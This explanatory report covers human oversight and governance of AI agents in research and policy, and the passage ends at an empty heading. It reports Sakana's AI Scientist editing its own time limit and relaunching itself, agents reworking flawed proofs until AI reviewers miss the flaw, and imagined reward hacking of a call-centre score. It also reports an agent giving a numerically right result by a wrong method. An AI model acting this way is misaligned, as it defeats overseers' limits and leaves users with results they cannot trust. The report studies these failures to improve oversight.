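# Governance and human oversight of AI systems that work across science, engineering and policy

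## What are these systems, and why are they hard to oversee?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems, propose and run experiments, write and test software, and draft options for governments. Until recently, only trained professionals did this work. Many of these systems are AI agents, which turn a goal into a plan and carry it out through software tools, data or equipment. Human oversight means supervising such a system so that people notice and correct its failures. Governance is the wider set of rules, institutions and responsibilities around that supervision. Both become harder when the system returns an answer that nobody specified beforehand.

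In science, for example, the biology system Robin uses agents that search the literature and agents that analyse data to generate hypotheses, propose experiments, interpret the results and update the hypotheses. In engineering, automated flow platforms run chemicals continuously through a reactor while software picks the conditions for the next run, to raise the yield and prepare the process for a larger scale. In policy, a health ministry might ask an agent how to shorten hospital waiting times. The agent would collect statistics, model a few measures and write a memorandum recommending one.

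### Four classes of system

Ross King, who led the work on Adam, an early robot scientist, includes both Robin and the flow platforms in his survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). He distinguishes four partly overlapping classes of system.

| Class | What it does | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assistant | Supports one or more research activities under close direction | Software for literature search or image interpretation | The question, the inputs and the conclusions |
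| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer | Robin | The objective, the data and the tools |
| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments | A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials | The objective and the range of possible experiments |
| AI scientist | Forms hypotheses, tests them by experiment and revises them | Adam, which studied the functions of yeast genes | The domain, the instruments and the permitted actions |

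The classes carry over to the other two fields reasonably well. A flow platform is a self-driving laboratory with an engineering objective, and the ministry's agent works much like an agentic scientific system, although its subject is not science. King reserves the last term for systems that join up most of the research cycle, but developers are less strict. Sakana AI, a software company, gave the name "The AI Scientist" to a 2024 program that works entirely on a computer, which King classes as an agentic system. His distinction favours his own machine, but it is useful for oversight, because a system that also acts on the physical world can wreck equipment or hurt someone if it sends a wrong command to a laboratory robot.

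King judged that by August 2026 every major component of research had been substantially automated, and that the remaining difficulty was joining them together. Language models (models trained on large amounts of text) could use software tools and coordinate long workflows, and robots could carry out protocols. He found no system with the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. People still chose the domain, and the systems rarely invented new experimental techniques or decided which problems mattered. His survey mainly covers empirical science. Mathematics, where developers released AI-written proofs of new results in 2026, does not depend on laboratory work. King also grades autonomy on six levels, separately from capability, because an institution may closely supervise even a very capable system for safety or legal reasons.

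### Problems without a known answer

Many tests of AI systems resemble school examinations, in which the examiner compares each answer with a known solution. Other tasks have no known answer but do have a fixed test of success. No chemist can say in advance which temperature and flow rate will give the best yield, but anyone can measure and compare the yields of different runs. An open-ended problem has neither a known answer nor a fixed test of success, and often the method is unspecified too. Examples include why a disease advances faster in some patients and the ministry's question about waiting times. A small change in the request can turn a measurable task into an open-ended one. If the chemist asks for a process that is safe, affordable and acceptable to the plant's neighbours, measuring the yield is no longer enough to determine whether the system has succeeded.

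The most obvious difficulty for an overseer is having no known correct answer to compare the system's output with. A British case illustrates this in government, although it involved a grade-standardising algorithm far simpler than an agent. In 2020, when the pandemic had stopped school examinations, the regulator Ofqual used the algorithm to set grades from each school's past results. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. That figure measures disagreement between the algorithm and the teachers, but it doesn't establish which was right, because nobody can know what grades the students would have earned in the cancelled examinations.

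An AI system's proposals are easier to test in science than in policy. King observes that nature, however hard to understand, does not set out to deceive the experimenter, while people in business and politics sometimes do. Researchers can therefore test a hypothesis from Robin in the laboratory, though this takes time and materials. Engineers can often build a prototype. A ministry usually introduces a measure once, in one country, and never observes what would have happened without it.

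When a problem is open-ended, an overseer who cannot check the answer will also find it hard to check the procedure. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish a method from what they call an agent's working. A method is an agreed way of doing a task, often validated by a research community, that lets others trust, repeat or dispute the result. An agent's working is the sequence of steps it generates and revises as it goes along, which may include shortcuts or substitutions that are not visible in the final result.

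A team in a computational biology laboratory tested agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies exposed to a small light to compare how fast they moved with the light on and with it off. The accepted procedure was to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's values fell within the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed on its output alone. But when the researchers checked its steps, they found a result that the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had used a single fly with plentiful data to represent all the others, and that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

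This is one episode from fieldwork, and Passi and Singh don't report how often agents make such errors. But it shows that an unacceptable procedure can produce a correct number. The team could see the agent's error because they knew the rule it had broken, "compute per fly, then average". On an open-ended problem there may be no such rule, so a reviewer who finds an unfamiliar step has to work out whether it is an error or a discovery.

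Expertise is also in short supply. Manheim and Homewood note that an overseer generally needs to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its design, and how its parts respond to change. Even a small task can require more than one kind of knowledge. In another exercise at the same fly laboratory, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. To check the work, the lead researcher plotted the left and right front legs to see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. Someone who did not know flies would not have known to look for this. He also described an error that the plot would not reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly passes data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The graph still looks plausible, so spotting the error takes programming knowledge.

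Overseeing a system that works across fields takes a wider range of expertise. Suppose an agent proposes a new treatment for drinking water, designs the plant and drafts the regulation to go with it. A chemist, a process engineer and a lawyer could each approve their own part without anyone examining the assumptions carried from one part to the next. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that operators who face complex or highly specialised data may also feel too poorly qualified to challenge an output, and so defer to the system's apparent expertise even where human judgment is needed.

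### From a goal to a plan, and from a plan to actions

People have long delegated tasks to machines. A driver relies on an airbag for safety, and a sensor monitors a river in a person's place. Passi and Singh argue that people in these cases hand over an action, while the user of an agent also hands over discretion, meaning the judgment about which procedure to follow.

These systems have two main parts. A language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it into steps, and an action layer carries them out by running code, searching files, calling outside services or operating instruments. The results go back to the model, which may revise the plan if a tool fails or the data are unexpected. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The work can drift from the request when the goal becomes a plan and again when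 the plan is carried out.

The ministry's request illustrates these stages. The official writes "shorten waiting times". The model takes this to mean the average wait across all hospitals, although the minister was worried about the longest waits, so the plan departs from the goal. The plan then calls for last year's figures from every region. One region's file will not open, and the agent substitutes figures from an earlier year, so the execution departs from the plan. The resulting memorandum may be fluent and well organised but mention neither choice. A reviewer will miss the first departure by checking only that the software ran without error, and the second by reading only the plan. When several agents share the work, further departures can occur because one agent can pass incomplete information to another.

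Detailed instructions help when somebody already knows the method. For an open-ended problem, they can set limits on the work, such as which data the agent may use, but they can't list the steps to a solution nobody has found. The fly laboratory debated how much detail to give its agent. A sparse prompt gave the goal, the data and the form of output, and left the method open. A full prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. The team's supervisor worried that a full prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent's success would owe more to the person who wrote the instructions. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt took more computation and so cost more.

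Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often, but still to fail sometimes. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise because people grow complacent.

### Loops, control and oversight

Three terms describe a person's role in overseeing an AI system. A human in the loop approves individual steps. A human on the loop watches the system run by itself and can intervene. A human in command sets the goals and decides whether the system is used at all. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list all three as ways of achieving oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), repeats them in its guide to the EU's AI Act and warns that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

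*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the terms to levels of risk and illustrates them with examples from clinical trials. A researcher who confirms the system's choice of trial participants is in the loop. When software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flags the ones it cannot handle, the person who handles those is on the loop. A researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions of safety risks is in command, but this role is hard to distinguish from that of a human in the loop. The Commission's wider meaning is more useful. In the ministry, the person in command is whoever decides whether an agent may work on waiting times at all.

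Legal scholars and philosophers distinguish between a person "in the loop" and a person "on the loop". Baum and Laux, whose taxonomy *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, treat this as a difference in kind rather than degree. For them, a person in the loop is part of the process, which produces no output without that person, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. They count only the second role as oversight in the proper sense.

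Practice seems to be moving towards the on-the-loop role. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), who work in energy, defence and other industries, described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to the on-the-loop role as confidence grows. Their expectations are weak evidence about whether the move is safe. Agents also blur the line between user and overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent that stops to ask its user for approval makes the user an overseer too, whether or not that person is equipped for the job.

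*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control consists of operational measures that act before or while a system runs to prevent failure, such as a block on deleting files or a person who halts a run. Oversight either reviews what has already happened, as in an audit of last month's decisions, or works at the level of policy and governance. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is oversight even when it takes place before release, because the testers find problems that somebody else has to fix.

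The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as a human in the loop of one larger system, and the factory is the same either way. In ordinary usage, human oversight includes a good deal of control. The EDPS regards intervention while a system is running as the most consequential form of oversight, though Manheim and Homewood would class it as control. Article 14 of the AI Act, headed "Human oversight", covers both the ability to detect anomalies and the ability to stop the system.

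The narrower terms are still useful because control requires either limits defined beforehand or a person who can judge on the spot what is allowed, and open-ended work often has neither. Engineers can set such limits for a fuel-injection pump, which works too fast for a human to supervise, because they know the system and the situations it will face. People can also limit an agent's actions, such as which files it may open or which instruments it may run. But they cannot write a limit that admits only correct answers to a question nobody has answered, and an expert may need weeks to judge an answer. Much of the checking must therefore happen in later review, which prevents harm only if someone can still act on the findings. An engineer who finds a flaw in a chemical process at the design stage can withdraw the design, but once the plant is running, the same finding may come too late to protect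 the people working there.

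## What makes human oversight effective?

Effective oversight requires a person to step in while a fault can still be corrected. Passi and Singh call this timely intervention, and they argue that it depends on three other conditions: knowledge, observation and control. Knowledge means having an adequate understanding of what the system can do, how it tends to fail and what its settings change. Observation means being able to see and interpret the system's intermediate steps as well as its output. Control means being able to direct the work, for example by limiting which data an agent may use or requiring a person's consent to certain actions.

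A stop button is of little use to the official who supervises the ministry's agent if she doesn't know that the agent sometimes replaces missing data, or if the log doesn't show her that it has just done so. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed focused on intervention and sometimes on control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt takes less effort to build than a readable account of what an agent has done. The market also tends to reward agents that finish without interruption.

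*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law drew up a similar list. Its four factors are epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers what Passi and Singh divide into knowledge and observation. Their division helps with agents, because a person can read a log of every step an agent took and still not understand it. Causal power corresponds roughly to control and intervention.

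Self-control and fitting intentions, which concern the overseer's own conduct, have no counterpart among Passi and Singh's conditions. An official may understand the agent's memorandum and have the authority to reject it, yet still let it through because the minister wants it by Friday. The seminar's participants distinguished oversight from the training, interface design and working conditions that make it possible. They also proposed measuring how well an AI system performs with and without its overseers, which is a sensible test because having an overseer does not prove that the overseer makes a difference. Neither group has measured how much each condition contributes to effective oversight.

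### Steering, monitoring and auditing

People can oversee an agent before, during and after its work, which Passi and Singh call steering, monitoring and auditing. Steering includes configuration, which sets boundaries such as a computing budget or a list of permitted folders, and guidance, which explains how to work within them. The fly laboratory's debate about sparse and full prompts concerned guidance. Sparse guidance leaves the agent free to misread the goal, but full guidance requires the user to foresee every important detail, which removes much of the benefit of delegating. The team also wanted to know whether an agent could succeed when the same task was phrased differently, and whether it could succeed repeatedly with identical instructions, since a single good run shows only that it sometimes succeeds.

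Configured limits can also fail, because they give people control only if the agent cannot change them. When experiments run by Sakana AI's program The AI Scientist exceeded a time limit, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Monitoring takes place while the agent works. In the laboratory's leg-labelling task, the agent had to calculate each leg's speed from its position, smooth the signal, and label the leg as standing on the ground when its speed was below a cutoff. The lead researcher could check the labels against the cutoff, which was shown as a line on the speed graph. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so they also had to line up with a separate record of when it walked.

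A few cues like these are much easier to follow than a scrolling log of everything the agent does, and Passi and Singh recommend that builders design displays around them. But the cues catch only failures that somebody anticipated, so they would miss the one-frame shift between Python and MATLAB. The case is also weak evidence about live supervision, because the team examined its agents' runs afterwards rather than watching them continuously. Passi and Singh expect live monitoring to be harder than later review, since the plan can change while someone is still reading it.

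Auditors review an agent's work after it has finished. One audit found that an agent had used a single fly to represent a whole group. Audits are difficult because agents can produce so much text. In a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and an auditor would have had to read 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Asking the agent to explain its work is a poor substitute for an audit, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

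### Automation bias and loss of skill

Overseers may fail to use even good records and controls. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to stay alert to it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed or followed its faulty prompts. Their error rates reached about 55%, even when they had the information to catch the mistake. Another Forum article, *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, cites a review in which wrong machine advice increased incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. Neither article names the research behind its figure, so the figures are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in any particular job.

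Accountability may reduce automation bias. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, who found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The paper does not give the size of the effect. A 1996 experiment also cannot show whether accountability helps a person faced with a 7,000-word log written by five agents.

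In some settings, people who disagree with a machine are usually right. A World Economic Forum article on human judgment describes more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. The figures match a study of Aidoc software that flags suspected pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. Respiratory Therapy reports that expert chest radiologists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them. DOTmed, a medical news site, adds that the algorithm missed 15% of the confirmed embolisms and the radiologists found them.

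An earlier conference report, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, gave less favourable figures for what appears to be the same research. The radiologist was right in 545 disagreements (77%) and the AI in 163 (23%). Radiologists were right more often in both versions, but the experts reviewed only the disagreements. If a radiologist accepted a wrong result from the AI, the scan counted as agreement and the experts never saw it, so the study leaves out the cases that matter most for automation bias.

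*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* avoids this problem by comparing the readings at three medical centres with a reference standard. The AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists working with the AI made 7. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms (36), while the radiologists more often missed an embolism (17). The combination may have done better because each could correct mistakes the other tended to make.

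Human readers are not always more accurate, though. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers 3,316 patients. Of the 717 who had an embolism, the radiologists' reports missed 60 and the algorithm missed 23. Always following the radiologist would therefore have missed more embolisms than always following the algorithm. In all of this evidence, experts could also settle the question by looking at the scan again, but no panel could settle a disagreement about the ministry's memorandum that way.

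Overriding a machine well also takes skill, which people keep by practising. *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the feel for what a contract has left out. Shen and Tamkin tested a related effect in a 2026 experiment by randomly assigning AI help to some of 52 software developers who were learning a new programming library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who used AI did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test without it, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). Participants who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores.

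The weaknesses were in conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which reviewers of AI-written code need. But the experiment was small and involved people learning something new. It supports the worry that future overseers will learn less, but does not show whether experienced ones forget what they know. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

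### Review capacity and sampling

Even alert and skilled reviewers can read only a limited amount. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

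AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared the output of 451 developers before and after each began using AI. To allow for company-wide trends, they compared these changes with those of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months, including 113 developers who never adopted the tools. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The company did not assign the tools at random, and two alternative methods gave weaker results that were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

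The strain on reviewers was clearer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company used AI reviewers to fill much of the gap, and they covered about 84% of pull requests by the end.

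He and colleagues detected no damage from this thinner review. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain later. The company was an unusually favourable place to adopt AI, with no spending limits on the tools, so other firms may not see the same gains.

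Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in attention across open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of changed code fell to 36% of their former rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for changes without them. The decline in both groups suggests either that reviewers had less attention for all their work or that much of the AI use left no trace.

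When people cannot read all of an agent's outputs, they can review a random sample. Suppose that 1% of the outputs are faulty, that the faults are independent, and that a reviewer reads 300 outputs. If the reviewer notices every fault, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the reviewer notices only half of the faults, each output has a 0.5% chance of revealing one, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. The reviewer would have to read about 600 outputs to get back to 95%.

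Checking a sample of outputs can alert an overseer that the system has a problem, but somebody still has to find the cause and the remaining faults. If about 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them.

The calculation also depends heavily on faults being independent. Suppose the agent writes its reports in batches of 100, each batch draws on one data file, and one file in a hundred is corrupt and spoils its whole batch. The overall fault rate is still 1%, but a reviewer who reads three complete batches has only a 3% chance of finding a corrupt one (1 − 0.99^3). Reading one report from each of 300 batches raises the chance back to 95%. No sample is large enough if the reviewer cannot recognise the fault, as with the one-frame shift. Sampling is also unsuitable for a single important output, such as the ministry's memorandum, which somebody has to examine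 in full.

### Blame without control

An overloaded reviewer may still get the blame for whatever goes wrong. Passi and Singh call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, a person who had little control over a system can take the blame for its failure and so protect the organisations that built and deployed it.

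The official at the ministry could easily end up in this position. The agent's builder decided what the log would show and her managers decided how long she had to read it, but she signed the memorandum. Accountability of the kind Mosier and colleagues studied might make her check harder, but it would not give her information that the log leaves out. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose work informed the Dagstuhl seminar, argue that overseers are effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. They say moral responsibility requires power over the system and access to the relevant facts, so appointing her to the role is not enough to make her responsible in this sense.

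Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may stop an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest an output, and give those people the time and training to do it. They also recommend securing access to the relevant logs before adopting a system, so that an investigation does not depend on the vendor agreeing to share them.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether the people who approve AI-produced work understand it, which counting reviews cannot show. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work. The proposal is designed for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Some of these companies report that AI already writes at least three quarters of their new code.

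The auditors first learn the company's systems and methods, as a new employee would. They then select a contribution, which is a meaningful unit of work such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains a model. They may choose it because it is important or because the records suggest that nobody read it closely, but they should pick some contributions at random so that their findings reveal trends. They study the code, results and decision records before they notify the team.

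The team attends a meeting at short notice, so members have little time to study work they never understood. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. No one has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer questions about each important aspect. The required depth of understanding depends on the subject.

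| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, research process | Thorough answers to detailed questions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
| Limited | Internal workings of AI models, root causes of their behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

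The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in a less critical part and sets a deadline for closing them. After a failure, the team must pause development of the contribution, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. Both pauses last until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

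The team may request corrections to a draft of the report, and either the team or its managers may appeal to a review board. The board can appoint a second group of auditors, but it should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to prepare. The pause normally continues during the appeal.

No company has yet tried this, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading criteria immature. They estimate that a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors and 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training or setting up their access. A large AI company could spare those hours. Smaller organisations might struggle to find auditors with the right expertise, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the method may be hard to extend more widely.

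The pilot might also reveal little. 22 random audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail, but only about a 20% chance if one in a hundred would. If the pilot found no gaps, the staff could have understood their work or the test could have been too weak. Auditors who depend on the company for fees or access also have a reason to be lenient. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues suggest is a mandatory audit by an outside body the company does not choose.

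They also anticipate the objection that audits would turn staff into moral crumple zones. They propose making understanding a collective duty and forbidding the company from disciplining individuals over the results. These rules protect staff only if managers follow them when a failed audit is delaying a release.

Even a well-run audit tests whether a team understands its results, not whether the results are correct. The grading criteria for findings and their analysis do not count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension, so a team could explain a mistaken result clearly and pass. If the ministry adapted the method, auditors could ask its officials which average the agent had used and where one region's figures came from. Good answers would show that the officials knew how the agent had reached its recommendation, but not that the recommendation would shorten waiting times.

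## How should people and AI divide the work?

Somebody has to define the problem before anyone can hand work to an AI system. A usable definition contains a goal, constraints and an acceptance test. Constraints are limits that every solution must respect, such as a budget or a law. An acceptance test is a check that a result must pass before anyone relies on it. The ministry's goal might be to reduce the number of patients who wait more than a year, without raising spending or delaying emergency care. One acceptance test might be that the agent's model, given only older data, predicts last year's waiting times to within 5%.

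People should write down the goals and the test for success before the work starts, because anyone who has already seen an attractive result is tempted to adjust the test to fit it. Google's AI co-mathematician, a workbench in which AI agents carry out open-ended research alongside a mathematician, builds this step into the software. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a user who wanted upper bounds for two variants of the moving sofa problem, the problem of finding the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. The coordinating agent asked which variant mattered more, and whether the user wanted to prove that a known lower bound was the best possible or to find any new upper bound. It then drafted a question and a set of goals, and the research began only after the user had corrected the wording and formally approved them.

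### When a result passes the test but misses the purpose

Richard Socher, in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*, imagines a company that tells an AI system to maximise customer satisfaction scores at its call centre. The system could send a million bots to make short calls and choose the top rating, or give customers $10,000 for every failed order. Either tactic would raise the scores but leave the company worse off. Developers call this reward hacking. It happens because a test usually measures something easier to observe than the real purpose, and a system that searches widely for ways to pass the test can find one that doesn't serve that purpose.

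Socher, who runs the AI company you.com, met a version of the problem when he and his colleagues used a simulated economy to look for good tax policies. They told the system to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. A policy could have scored well while wrecking the environment, which the formula left out. Socher wants a new profession of specialists who write such targets and look for their loopholes. They could help, but no specialist can settle the political question of how much growth a country should give up for equality.

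A small example from research in 2024 is Sakana AI's program The AI Scientist, which tried to extend its own time limit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces one of its edits, which changed the limit from two hours to four. The edited experiment could then have finished within the limit, but the limit no longer constrained the program. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in another run the program kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in. The developers had only minimally isolated the program from the rest of the computer, and they had left the time limit in code it could change.

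That system is now two years old, but its successor, The AI Scientist-v2, has had trouble too. In a test described in *ScientistOne* (2026), 10 of the 15 papers it wrote were flagged for violating the task's specification. This is weak evidence about the program as released, because the testers were promoting a rival system and had to modify or create 16 source files to run Sakana's program on their tasks.

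Developers can deny an agent access to the test that decides whether its work is accepted. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that works in an isolated environment without access to the scoring program. A separate part of the system grades each solution without using the agent's account of what it ran. The agent may propose new tests, but they take effect only after a person approves them. In a fully autonomous mode, three automatic checks replace that approval: a trial on known cases, an adversarial audit and a blind recheck of the final result.

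This protects the test from the agent, but it doesn't fix a bad test. The call-centre bots would pass even a tamper-proof satisfaction survey. For an open-ended problem, the test covers only part of what people want, so somebody has to compare the final result with the original goal. The goal may also change along the way. In one project on the AI co-mathematician, the agents found that a conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but appeared to hold for larger values, and then worked on the corrected version. Changing the question was sensible, but the person who asked it needs to know.

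### Levels of autonomy

Once the problem is clear, people have to decide how much of the work to hand over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels, each named after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, uses the same scale. The last column below applies this scale to the ministry.

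| Level | User's role | Who does what | The ministry's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | The official asks for one chart at a time |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point | The official rewrites part of the agent's model |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which waits matter most |
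| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only at failures, risky steps or points that need consent | The agent asks before it requests patient records |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can watch or switch it off | The official reads the activity log |

An approver is a human in the loop, an observer is a human on the loop, and whoever chooses the level of autonomy is the human in command. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* puts Sakana's program at level 5 and warns that approvers at level 4 may lose interest and give meaningless approvals.

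Organisations should describe how people and AI divide the work as well as naming the level, because the names are not standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out one scale in which the "consultant" is an AI system that helps when a person calls on it, and another in which the consultant is the user. Two companies could both report that they work at consultant level and mean nearly opposite things.

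A single project can also use several levels. The ministry might let an agent search the literature at level 5 but keep the choice of recommendation at level 2. A missed article does little harm, and someone can find it later.

### Four working arrangements

Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin both leave laboratory work to people. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) explains that several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament, while scientists supply inputs and feedback. Tests of Co-Scientist covered new uses for existing drugs, new drug targets and an explanation of antimicrobial resistance. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that these included laboratory tests of drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia.

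Robin takes on more of the research cycle because it also interprets the experimental results. Ghareeb and Chang (*Robin*, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells in the retina engulf and clear material, and selected ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use for other purposes. Ghareeb and Chang call the system semi-autonomous because it automates the intellectual steps of research but not the physical ones.

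This division gives people a checkpoint, since no laboratory experiment runs until someone decides it is worth running. But people can still read too much into the result. Ghareeb and Chang write of identifying a novel treatment, but *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes the evidence as validation in cell culture, which cannot show that the drug helps patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns that people can mistake a hypothesis worth testing for a broader discovery.

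The AI co-mathematician involves its user more continuously. A coordinating agent splits the project into parallel strands, and AI reviewers must approve each strand's report. The coordinating agent asks for help if the work stalls, and the user can step in at any time.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups, algebraic structures that can be described by a list of relations. The problem asks whether every finite group has a list from which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. One strand of the system's work tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. An AI reviewer had already marked the first proof that came back as flawed, but Lackenby saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, he generalised the result, and a final AI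 review found two minor issues for him to fix. He concluded that the system works best when the user knows the area.

Zheng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their own product, and they report that other users found it less effective. They also report that when an agent cannot repair a flawed argument, it sometimes keeps revising it until the AI reviewers can no longer detect the flaw. This is relatively rare, but it undermines the arrangement because nothing prompts the system to ask for help with a proof that its reviewers have approved. Such arguments are also hard for people to untangle. At other times the agents never agree, and their revisions degenerate into invented reasoning.

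*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* helps a person oversee a whole body of work rather than individual results. Pal and Mueller (2026) applied it to the first 103 papers by FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 continuous hours. The software maps the papers by topic, shows how the topics shift over time and collects recurring criticisms from their reviews. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and thin statistical checks were more common in the low-scoring papers. A researcher can use these patterns to choose which papers to read.

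But the map depends heavily on the quality of those reviews, which came from an automated reviewer. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, a range labelled acceptable. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review, and that their own software does not validate scientific claims. If the reviewer missed the same mistake in 50 papers, the map would not show it.

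None of these arrangements tests what happens when agents choose the direction of research themselves. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of six agents the main questions from three recent AI papers, withheld the findings and let them work without human help. Their system, Station, recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, against 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 and at most 20.6% for The AI Scientist-v2. Station did worst, at 41.9%, on the task that gave the agents the most freedom, where they often tried to improve a network's memory instead of investigating how it worked.

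Du and Chung compare this drift towards easier questions to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there. They countered it with a supervising agent that held the others to their research proposals and with regular prompts to reconsider the value of the work. Removing both reduced recovery on one task from 75.8% to 57.9%. The score measures agreement with what human researchers found, so a good discovery outside the original paper would not raise it. Even so, the agents spent considerable effort on directions that researchers find unpromising, which supports King's view that people are still better at identifying important questions.

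### Do people and AI do better together?

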